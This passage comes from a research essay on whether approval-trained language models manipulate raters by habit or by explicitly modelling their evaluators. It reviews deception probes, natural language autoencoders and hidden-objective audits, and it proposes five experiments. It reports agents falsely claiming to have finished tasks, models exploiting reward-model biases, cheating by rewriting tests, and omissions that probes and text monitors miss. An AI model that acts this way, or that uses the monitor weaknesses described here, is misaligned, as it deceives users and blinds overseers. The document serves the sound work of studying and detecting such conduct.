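A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many separate features, which researchers can interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. The fastest team, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found that it activated a feature for reward-model biases. Some of the invented documents also activated this feature, and reading them explained the rest of the model's behavior. The third team reached the same answer by writing the opening words of the model's replies, such as a phrase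 about what it should remember not to mention, and noticing that it kept bringing up reward models.

So auditors can find an explicit aim, even one that a model has learned to hide. But all three teams that succeeded did so by finding the documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts in the main body of training data they received. Ordinary approval training needs no such documents. If raters dislike hedges, the model learns this from thousands of separate scores. Marks and colleagues warn that their setup may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data.

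The audit also doesn't show that approval training produces such an aim, because Marks and colleagues used documents to tell the model what the rewarded habits had in common. When they left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model exploited reward models' biases much less. Rewarding 47 habits wasn't enough to produce a general tendency to please reward models unless the model also knew what connected them.

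This comparison gives some support to the view that situational awareness turns habits into the pursuit of a goal, because the same rewards had a much broader effect on a model that knew something about its evaluators. However, a model in ordinary training would have to work out its evaluators' biases for itself, without being told that they belong together.

The learned objective also falls short of claim 4. Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings and don't require the model to represent it internally. A model that puts chocolate in a stew because reward models score recipes with chocolate higher needn't represent anyone as having a false belief. An auditor who found this aim would have detected reward-seeking, but not necessarily an intention to deceive.

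### What deception probes learn to read

A probe for deception learns whatever separates its deceptive examples from its honest ones. Researchers usually have to tell a model to lie to get deceptive examples, so many probes are trained on instructed lies. Such a probe may pick up the instruction, the role the model is playing, or the falsehood itself instead of the intent, since these also differ between the two sets.

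Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with two published probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs of prompts that told the model to complete a fact honestly or deceptively, and the other on scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave both probes text that contained falsehoods but wasn't meant to deceive anyone. In one test, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene and recited the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

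Both probes wrongly classified 87% to 100% of the recitals as deceptive, and did the same with sarcasm and with a game in which the player must give wrong answers. Their error rate was much lower, always below 36%, when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, the probe trained on role-play wrongly flagged it as deceptive 96% of the time, and the other probe did so only 4% of the time.

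The results for translation and paraphrase show that the probes don't react to every lie in the text. They may respond when a model states a falsehood in its own voice, whether it is lying, acting or joking. The probes were supposed to detect the same thing, so their different results for the peasant show how much depends on the training examples. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes and this model.

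False alarms suggest what a probe would miss, though they don't directly measure how much. The assistant that hides its doubts does so by leaving out a phrase. It hasn't been told to lie or play a character, and its answer has a 60% chance of being true. A probe that relies on falsehood or role-play would not detect the omission.

An omission may also leave only a brief trace. Probes score each token and then combine the scores, often by averaging. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the probe gives 0.9 to the four tokens where the assistant drops its caveat and 0.1 to the rest. The average is

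(4 × 0.9 + 196 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.116,

which is barely above the 0.1 that an entirely honest answer would get. Taking the highest score instead would catch the omission, but then one misleading token in an honest answer would be enough to cause a false alarm.

### High scores and missed cases

Newer probes are good at detecting some lies that nobody asked the model to tell. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or tidying a mailbox, and put them under pressure with broken tools, usage limits or conflicting orders. Some agents then reported success when they had failed. One agent used up its search quota without deleting anything, then told the user it had deleted all the relevant emails.

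A probe for such false claims reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979, but it missed many of them when its threshold allowed few false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the 37 runs that contained a false claim. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

Suppose that a company applied such a probe to 10,000 one-turn reports, of which 100 contained a false claim. With the strict threshold it would flag

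0.189 × 100 ≈ 19 false reports and 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 honest ones,

and miss 81. With the loose threshold it would catch all 100, along with 495 honest ones. This could be useful if somebody had time to read 595 reports, but the probe couldn't settle a case by itself.

The test also contained very few omissions. Zhang and colleagues built separate probes for concealment and evasive wording, but adding these categories raised the number of positive cases only from 37 to 39. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a probe would detect a missing caveat.

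A more basic limitation for studying intent is that the agents in this test were Gemini models, whose activations aren't available to outside researchers. Zhang and colleagues instead fed the transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. Their probe can detect signs of a false report that GLM-4.7-Flash represents when it processes the transcript, which may well help an auditor. It can't detect what the Gemini agent represented when it wrote the report, so in principle it would work equally well on a model that lied by habit.

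### Who decides which examples are deceptive

To check a detector of intent, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model intended to deceive. Gupta and colleagues draw on an argument by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, who think many of the behaviours researchers label as deceptive could be reflexive responses to cues in the prompt. A model might say something false because the scenario seems to call for it, without any plan involving the listener. Researchers can label known falsehoods instead of intent, or rely on what the model wrote in its chain of thought, but neither method establishes whether the model intended to deceive.

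Approval training makes the problem circular. Suppose researchers label an answer deceptive whenever the assistant was unsure but didn't hedge. If the assistant omits hedges by reflex, those examples contain no intent, and a probe trained on them will learn whatever else they share. It might still score well on new answers, because they share it too. To label the examples correctly, the researchers would first have to know whether the omission was a reflex, which is what they wanted to use the probe to find out.

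Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Gupta and colleagues checked a published deception benchmark whose creators report 97.1% agreement with human judges. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact without which the model couldn't know it was being asked to deceive someone. One prompt asked the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation without mentioning that the donation hadn't taken place. A model that complied would be labeled deceptive even though it had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

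Zhang and colleagues call a report deceptive if it makes a misleading claim that the record contradicts, or if it misleads the user about a problem the agent had already seen. This definition sensibly leaves out intent, which makes the labels much easier to check. A probe trained on them detects misleading reports, but we can't infer from its success whether the agent planned to mislead anyone.

### Turning activations into text

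A probe tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance, but they can also get an open-ended description of what a model represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, produce output that itself needs a lot of interpretation. The natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences instead, and Anthropic used it to look for thoughts about graders that a model hadn't written down.

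Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the activation h at a single token and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error

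‖h − ĥ‖².

Training rewards informative descriptions because the second copy can't recover important information that the description omits. The finished tools recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't reward a description for being true. The two copies first learn a readable style from summaries written by another model, but after that a false statement is acceptable if it helps the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that further training doesn't reduce it. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentioned. Naming the wrong source from the right period may still bring the second copy close to the right activation, which would explain why false claims tend to get the details wrong but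 the theme right. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true.

These errors were measurable only because the descriptions could be compared with the text, and no such check exists for a claim that the model is thinking about its grader. The best available substitute is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, using a version of the test in which a user asks for an odd number but the prompt indicates that even ones earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the tool's descriptions did. The researchers changed the reward in the descriptions to a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the prompt. The model then gave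 odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random change of the same kind.

This is good evidence for claim 2 in a case where monitoring the model's text would have found nothing. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making them more prominent. But the prompt stated the reward openly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the model's behaviour on it was brittle. A state about what a rater will fail to notice might be harder to describe and edit.

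They also gave the tool to automated auditors, which examined a model with the hidden aim that Marks and colleagues devised. These auditors did better than ones with other tools and could succeed without seeing the training data. This removes the objection that the original audit depended on finding the training documents. However, researchers had still put the aim into the model.

Anthropic used the tool when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes rather than relying on individual claims, and they used other methods to check the hypotheses the descriptions suggested. This caution seems right given the rate of false claims.

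### Modelling the evaluator without being caught

Even if a capable assistant explicitly represents its raters in detail, as some expect, intent-based detection could still fail, for reasons that call for different remedies.

A model may register something about its evaluator, or about the falsity of its own answer, without using it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 do a sum with a calculator tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. A second method, which traces how features contribute to an output, indicated that the model had worked out the answer in advance and given it more weight than the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy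 but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

A detector that searched for any representation of deceit would have flagged this answer. If such representations are common, the flags stop being informative. Suppose that an assistant represents its rater in 60% of its answers, that 5% of its answers mislead people, and that the two are unrelated because the misleading ones come from habit. Among 1,000 answers, the detector would flag

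0.6 × 50 = 30 misleading answers and 0.6 × 950 = 570 harmless ones.

Of the flagged answers, 5% would be misleading, the same share as among all the answers, so the detector would be no better than picking answers at random. This is a realistic worry, because most of the grader awareness that Anthropic found in its coding environments was the kind that merely registers a grader. The remedy is to intervene on the representation, as in any test of claim 2.

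**The model may represent its motive as kindness.** In the 2024 experiment with simulated users, the motivated reasoning in the scratchpads mostly presented harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant could justify leaving out hedges in the same way. It might represent that doubts would worry this reader, that a plain answer will reassure her, and that she needs reassurance. This detailed model of the reader would shape the answer, but it would look very different from the states that accompany an instructed lie.

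A probe for deceit could easily miss manipulation that the assistant thinks of as kindness, and a monitor reading the same thoughts in a chain of thought might approve of them. People who tell white lies often describe them as tact, but they still mislead their listeners. A more suitable detector would ignore intent and compare what the assistant represents about the answer with what it tells the reader. If the assistant represents the answer as uncertain but tells the reader it is certain, it misleads the reader even if it means well. Such a detector would need a reliable reading of the assistant's confidence.

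**The reasoning may stay out of the text.** A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss such reasoning, as the test with even numbers shows, but the activations would still be available. Better tools could more plausibly fix this failure than the others, though their success would depend on what they are designed to detect. If an assistant silently represented that its rater had no way to check an answer, a general description of its activations might mention this, while a probe trained on actors and liars might miss it. Developers also have to be careful how they use a working detector, since training a model against a detector can make the detector less effective.

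The failures can also occur together. An assistant might represent, without writing it down, that a short, confident answer is best for an anxious patient, and give one when its diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. A text monitor would detect nothing, and a deceit probe would probably not fire. A natural language autoencoder might describe an intent to reassure the patient. Somebody would then have to notice that the answer should have contained a warning, and they could do that by checking the answer against the assistant's confidence, without knowing its motives.

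## Experiments that would separate the two views

The dispute is about highly capable models that know a lot about their own training and learn from human ratings. Researchers have studied the internals of highly capable models mostly on coding and agent tasks scored by automated graders. They have studied training on people's approval mostly in small models, usually with simulated people.

A stronger model trained on approval could manipulate its raters out of habit or represent the manipulation explicitly, and we can't simply extend either kind of evidence to it. An 8-billion-parameter model may rely on habits because it is too weak to model its raters well. OpenAI's o3 may have followed graders over people because people's opinions didn't affect its reward.

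### Large models that already learn from people

Some companies train fairly large models on approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's reward came mainly from the preferences of trained annotators. Training went too far in the twelfth version. The reward model scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users but on only 43.7% of internal ones. The twelfth version also used far more emojis, and a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%.

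Nie and colleagues measured engagement and style, which can't reveal what the model represented, so their results don't show whether its overuse of emojis was a habit, as it appears to be. Their reinforcement learning rewarded only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so the model got no practice at noticing a suspicious user and regaining their trust, which is where explicit modelling should help most.

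Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses to its model Composer into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick with broken commands, but selection alone could also explain it.

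### Five tests and their predictions

All five tests below could use the assistant that hides its doubts. Researchers would first ask it each question many times, with no rater in view, to estimate how reliable its answers are. They would then count how often it gives an unreliable answer without a warning. This count measures manipulation without requiring anyone to judge the assistant's intentions.

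| Test | Prediction if capable models represent what evaluators believe | Prediction if the skill stays a set of habits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train matched models with uniform or varied raters, and with or without knowledge of their training | With varied raters and knowledge of training, the assistant hides doubts from new raters who can't check its answers | The assistant treats new raters much like familiar ones, whatever it knows about training |
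| 2. Instil opposite beliefs about what raters like | Manipulation follows the belief | Manipulation stays about the same |
| 3. Suppress the representation of the evaluator | Manipulation falls sharply | Manipulation barely changes |
| 4. Follow checkpoints through training | The representation affects answers before manipulation rises, or as it does | Manipulation rises first, and the representation affects answers later or never |
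| 5. Fix a detector before training | The detector flags misleading answers that arise unprompted | The detector misses them, although it works on planted cases |

### Varying the raters and what the model knows

The first test needs four copies of one model. Two copies train with raters who all dislike hedges and can't check answers. The other two train with raters who differ in taste and in what they can check, because if the raters differed only in taste, the model might learn only a set of styles. Before this training, one copy in each pair reads documents about how companies train models on ratings, and the other reads equally long documents about something else.

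The documents shouldn't mention hedges or describe models that mislead people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the most direct evidence of models adapting to their evaluators comes from experiments that told the models about their training. If the documents also suggested how to respond, the test would measure how well the model follows suggestions.

After training, each copy meets kinds of rater it has never seen. Researchers measure how much more often it hides doubts from raters who can't check than from raters who can. A fixed habit gives a difference of zero. Suppose the results, in percentage points, are these invented numbers:

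| | No knowledge of training | Knowledge of training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform raters | 1 | 3 |
| Varied raters | 10 | 35 |

If knowledge added 2 points with uniform raters and 25 with varied ones, that would support the idea that situational awareness leads to modelling of evaluators where training rewards it. If knowledge added nothing with either kind of rater group, variety among raters might still matter, but situational awareness would not be the cause.

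The four copies also need to start with similar motives, because *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning tends to amplify whichever motive already dominates.

Simulated raters would make the test affordable. El and Zou provide some support for using them, because models they trained to sell to simulated customers also became better at selling to real people. But real raters disagree in messier ways. Nie and colleagues' reward models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's preference only about 60% of the time, compared with about 71% for preferences that three annotators shared. Some of that disagreement is probably carelessness, which gives a model nothing to learn, so the raters in the experiment should differ consistently and in ways the model can detect.

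### Changing what the model believes about raters

For the second test, researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' contrastive method with people in place of the grader. One copy of the approval-trained assistant would learn that raters reward plain answers while the company's leadership wants candour about doubts, and the other would learn the reverse.

A difference between the copies would show only that the assistant adapts to raters' tastes. To test whether it takes into account what raters will believe, researchers could train another pair of copies. Both would learn that raters like plain answers and punish the mistakes they notice. One would also learn that raters receive a list of correct answers, while the other would learn that they don't. If the assistant hid its doubts mainly when it believed raters had no list, it would be using its beliefs about what they could find out.

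A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the documents may not have instilled a usable belief. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), finetuning on synthetic documents made a Llama model judge reward hacking more favourably, but training on reward hacking still made the model misaligned more broadly. A model can evidently express a new belief that doesn't change what it learns to do. Researchers should check that the belief about raters affects some other choice, such as how many sources the assistant cites. If the number of sources changed and the hedges didn't, habit would better explain the hedges.

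Finetuning can also disturb behaviour by itself. When Gupta and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions counted as misaligned. Comparing the two copies with each other cancels most of this effect.

### Suppressing the representation of the evaluator

The third test most directly measures how much the assistant depends on a representation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers it is unsure of to raters who can't check them, and hides its doubt in 40% of those answers. Researchers find a direction in its activations that represents what the rater will be able to find out, remove that direction, and ask the same questions again.

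If manipulation falls to 8%, the share that depended on the representation is

(40 − 8) / 40 = 80%.

If it falls only to 38%, the share is

(40 − 38) / 40 = 5%.

The fall to 8% suggests that the manipulation depends on the representation, and the fall to 38% suggests that it is a habit, provided the assistant's general ability is unchanged.

Suppression can damage other skills. If the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell from 75% to 50%, it might have stopped hiding doubts because its answers had become muddled. The intervention might also have made it hedge everything, which researchers can check with questions it is almost certain to answer correctly. A rise in hedging on those questions from 5% to 60% would show that it had.

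Removing an unrelated direction of similar strength provides another comparison. If that alone lowered manipulation from 40% to 30%, then only the remaining

30 − 8 = 22 points

would be due to the representation of the rater.

These controls seem feasible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering greatly reduced reward hacking without comparable losses in coherence or ability. Gupta and colleagues point to an earlier study as a model for such work. In that study, removing a single direction from several open models stopped them from refusing harmful requests but preserved nearly all their general ability.

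With 1,000 answers in each condition, a small fall, such as from 40% to 38%, has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the true fall could be zero or as much as about 6 points. Scoring adds further error. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The same judge model should therefore score both conditions, with the condition labels hidden.

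The intervention may also have missed its target. Gupta and colleagues note that the direction that best predicts a behaviour often differs from the one that best changes it. One check is to ask the assistant which of two raters would notice a given mistake. If it answers as well after the intervention as before, it still has the information, and a fall to 38% is little evidence about habit.

A small experiment illustrates these difficulties. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. They suppressed a direction for taking shortcuts while the models generated their training answers. After training, the larger model cheated on 72.3% of problems, compared with 99.9% without suppression, and the smaller one cheated on 53.4%, compared with 78.9%. Scores on two other programming benchmarks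 didn't fall, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the reduction in cheating.

However, the direction didn't represent the evaluator. Wu and Tang built it from pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing the problem, because the metric counts closures, and the second describes fixing the problem properly. Both mention the metric, so most of what they share about evaluation cancels out. The suppression also took place during training, so the models could learn other ways to cheat, and their remaining cheating doesn't show how much a finished model would depend on the direction. To help settle the dispute about approval training, researchers should suppress the representation of the rater after training ends.

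### Following the model through training

In the fourth test, researchers should repeat the suppression experiment at every checkpoint and record when the concept of a rater begins to affect the assistant's answers. Recording only when a probe can first read that concept would provide little evidence, because pretraining probably supplies it.

The checkpoints also need to start early. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training to imitate sample answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

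If manipulation follows the same pattern, researchers who start their study at approval training will find manipulation already there and won't be able to tell what came first. But the preference training in these models used fixed pairs of answers. Training that repeatedly collects ratings of the model's latest answers could add more manipulation, as it did in the 2024 experiment with simulated users.

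Checkpoints should also be close together. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models tried to cheat and failed, turned to honest attempts, and then began to cheat successfully, all within about 25 of 200 training steps. Saving the model every 50 steps would have missed the sequence. Cheating rose together with the shortcut direction, while a direction for evaluation awareness rose moderately in one model and stayed nearly flat in the other. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represented cheating mainly as taking a shortcut. This supports the implicit view only weakly, because the models were small and the sentences used to derive the evaluation direction describe being watched and judged, which differs from knowing what a grader will miss.

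The order of events could also fit neither view in its simplest form. Suppose suppressing the assistant's representation of raters lowers manipulation from 20% to 5% early in training, but only from 40% to 37% at the end (these numbers are also invented). The assistant would first have relied on that representation and later turned the resulting behavior into a habit. A detector that worked on early checkpoints would then fail on the released model.

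### Fixing the detector in advance

In the fifth test, researchers would build a detector and choose its threshold before approval training begins. They would keep it out of the training so the assistant couldn't learn to avoid it. Afterwards, they would apply it to whatever manipulation had arisen.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, come close to this at large scale. They trained lie detectors on the activations of models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, then trained the models on a simulated labeller's choices. The labeller preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie, and 12% of the time if the detector flagged it. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers containing undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the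 largest.

This is encouraging for developers who want to use detectors while collecting ratings. It is weaker evidence about unprompted manipulation, because the training data already contained a truthful and a deceptive answer to every question, and the detector influenced which one was preferred. The detector also read the original model's activations as that model processed the answer, so it could work without any sign of intent in the trained model. It raised many more false alarms when its training examples came from a different dataset, and unprompted manipulation will probably differ from any examples researchers prepare.

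*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses another part of the design by testing a monitoring model on kinds of behaviour absent from its training, such as 1,500 cases of possible sycophancy. A case counts as sycophantic if the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's stated view, so the label doesn't presuppose intent.

If the detector misses a misleading answer, the suppression test can help to show whether the detector is too weak or there was no intent to find. In the invented example, the assistant misled raters in 400 of 1,000 answers before suppression and in 80 afterwards. For simplicity, suppose that suppression restored the missing warning in 320 answers and changed nothing in the other 80. The detector's results might then be:

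| Misleading answers | Number | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Warning returned after suppression | 320 | 240 (75%) |
| Warning still missing | 80 | 8 (10%) |

The detector found most of the 320 manipulative answers that depended on the representation. Its low score on the other 80 is poor evidence that it is weak, since those answers probably came from habit. If it had flagged only 10% of the 320, it would have missed a representation that was there. In practice, the assistant's answers vary between attempts, so researchers would have to repeat each question many times before sorting it into either group.

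Researchers should also test the detector on planted cases in the same task, such as by instructing the assistant to hide its doubts from raters who can't check its answers. If the detector catches these cases, a later result where it flags nothing would be more informative, though the detector could still be too weak.

### Results that should change minds

Experiments should test each view under the conditions where its argument is strongest. Results from a weak model that learned one habit from identical raters shouldn't count against explicit modelling. But those who expect explicit modelling should change their minds if a highly capable model, trained with varied raters and well informed about its training, still hid doubts at nearly the same rate after suppression. The evidence against their view would be especially strong if the suppression had clearly removed the model's ability to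 predict what raters would notice.

Those who expect manipulation to be a habit could accept that a model plans its lies in long conversations with a suspicious user. They should change their minds if suppressing the explicit representation cut manipulation from 40% to 8% in short exchanges with similar raters, where a habit would earn just as much reward. Evidence that the representation had affected answers from the start of training would weaken their position further.

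Some combinations of results would correct the experiment or the question:

- The assistant may adapt to what raters like and ignore what they can check. It would then be pursuing approval without using anyone's false belief.
- New beliefs about raters may change its behaviour while suppression doesn't. The assistant must be using the new information somewhere, so the researchers probably suppressed the wrong direction.
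- Suppression may work while new beliefs have no effect. That would suggest a reflex that occurs whenever the assistant represents a rater, whatever that rater wants.

Results could also differ between settings. Suppose suppression lowers manipulation from 40% to 8% in long conversations but only from 40% to 38% in single answers. Averaged over equal numbers of each, manipulation falls from 40% to 23%, which wrongly suggests moderate dependence in both settings. Researchers would then have to test each setting separately and change one feature at a time, such as conversation length, whether the task looks graded, or whether the assistant leaves out a doubt or states a falsehood.
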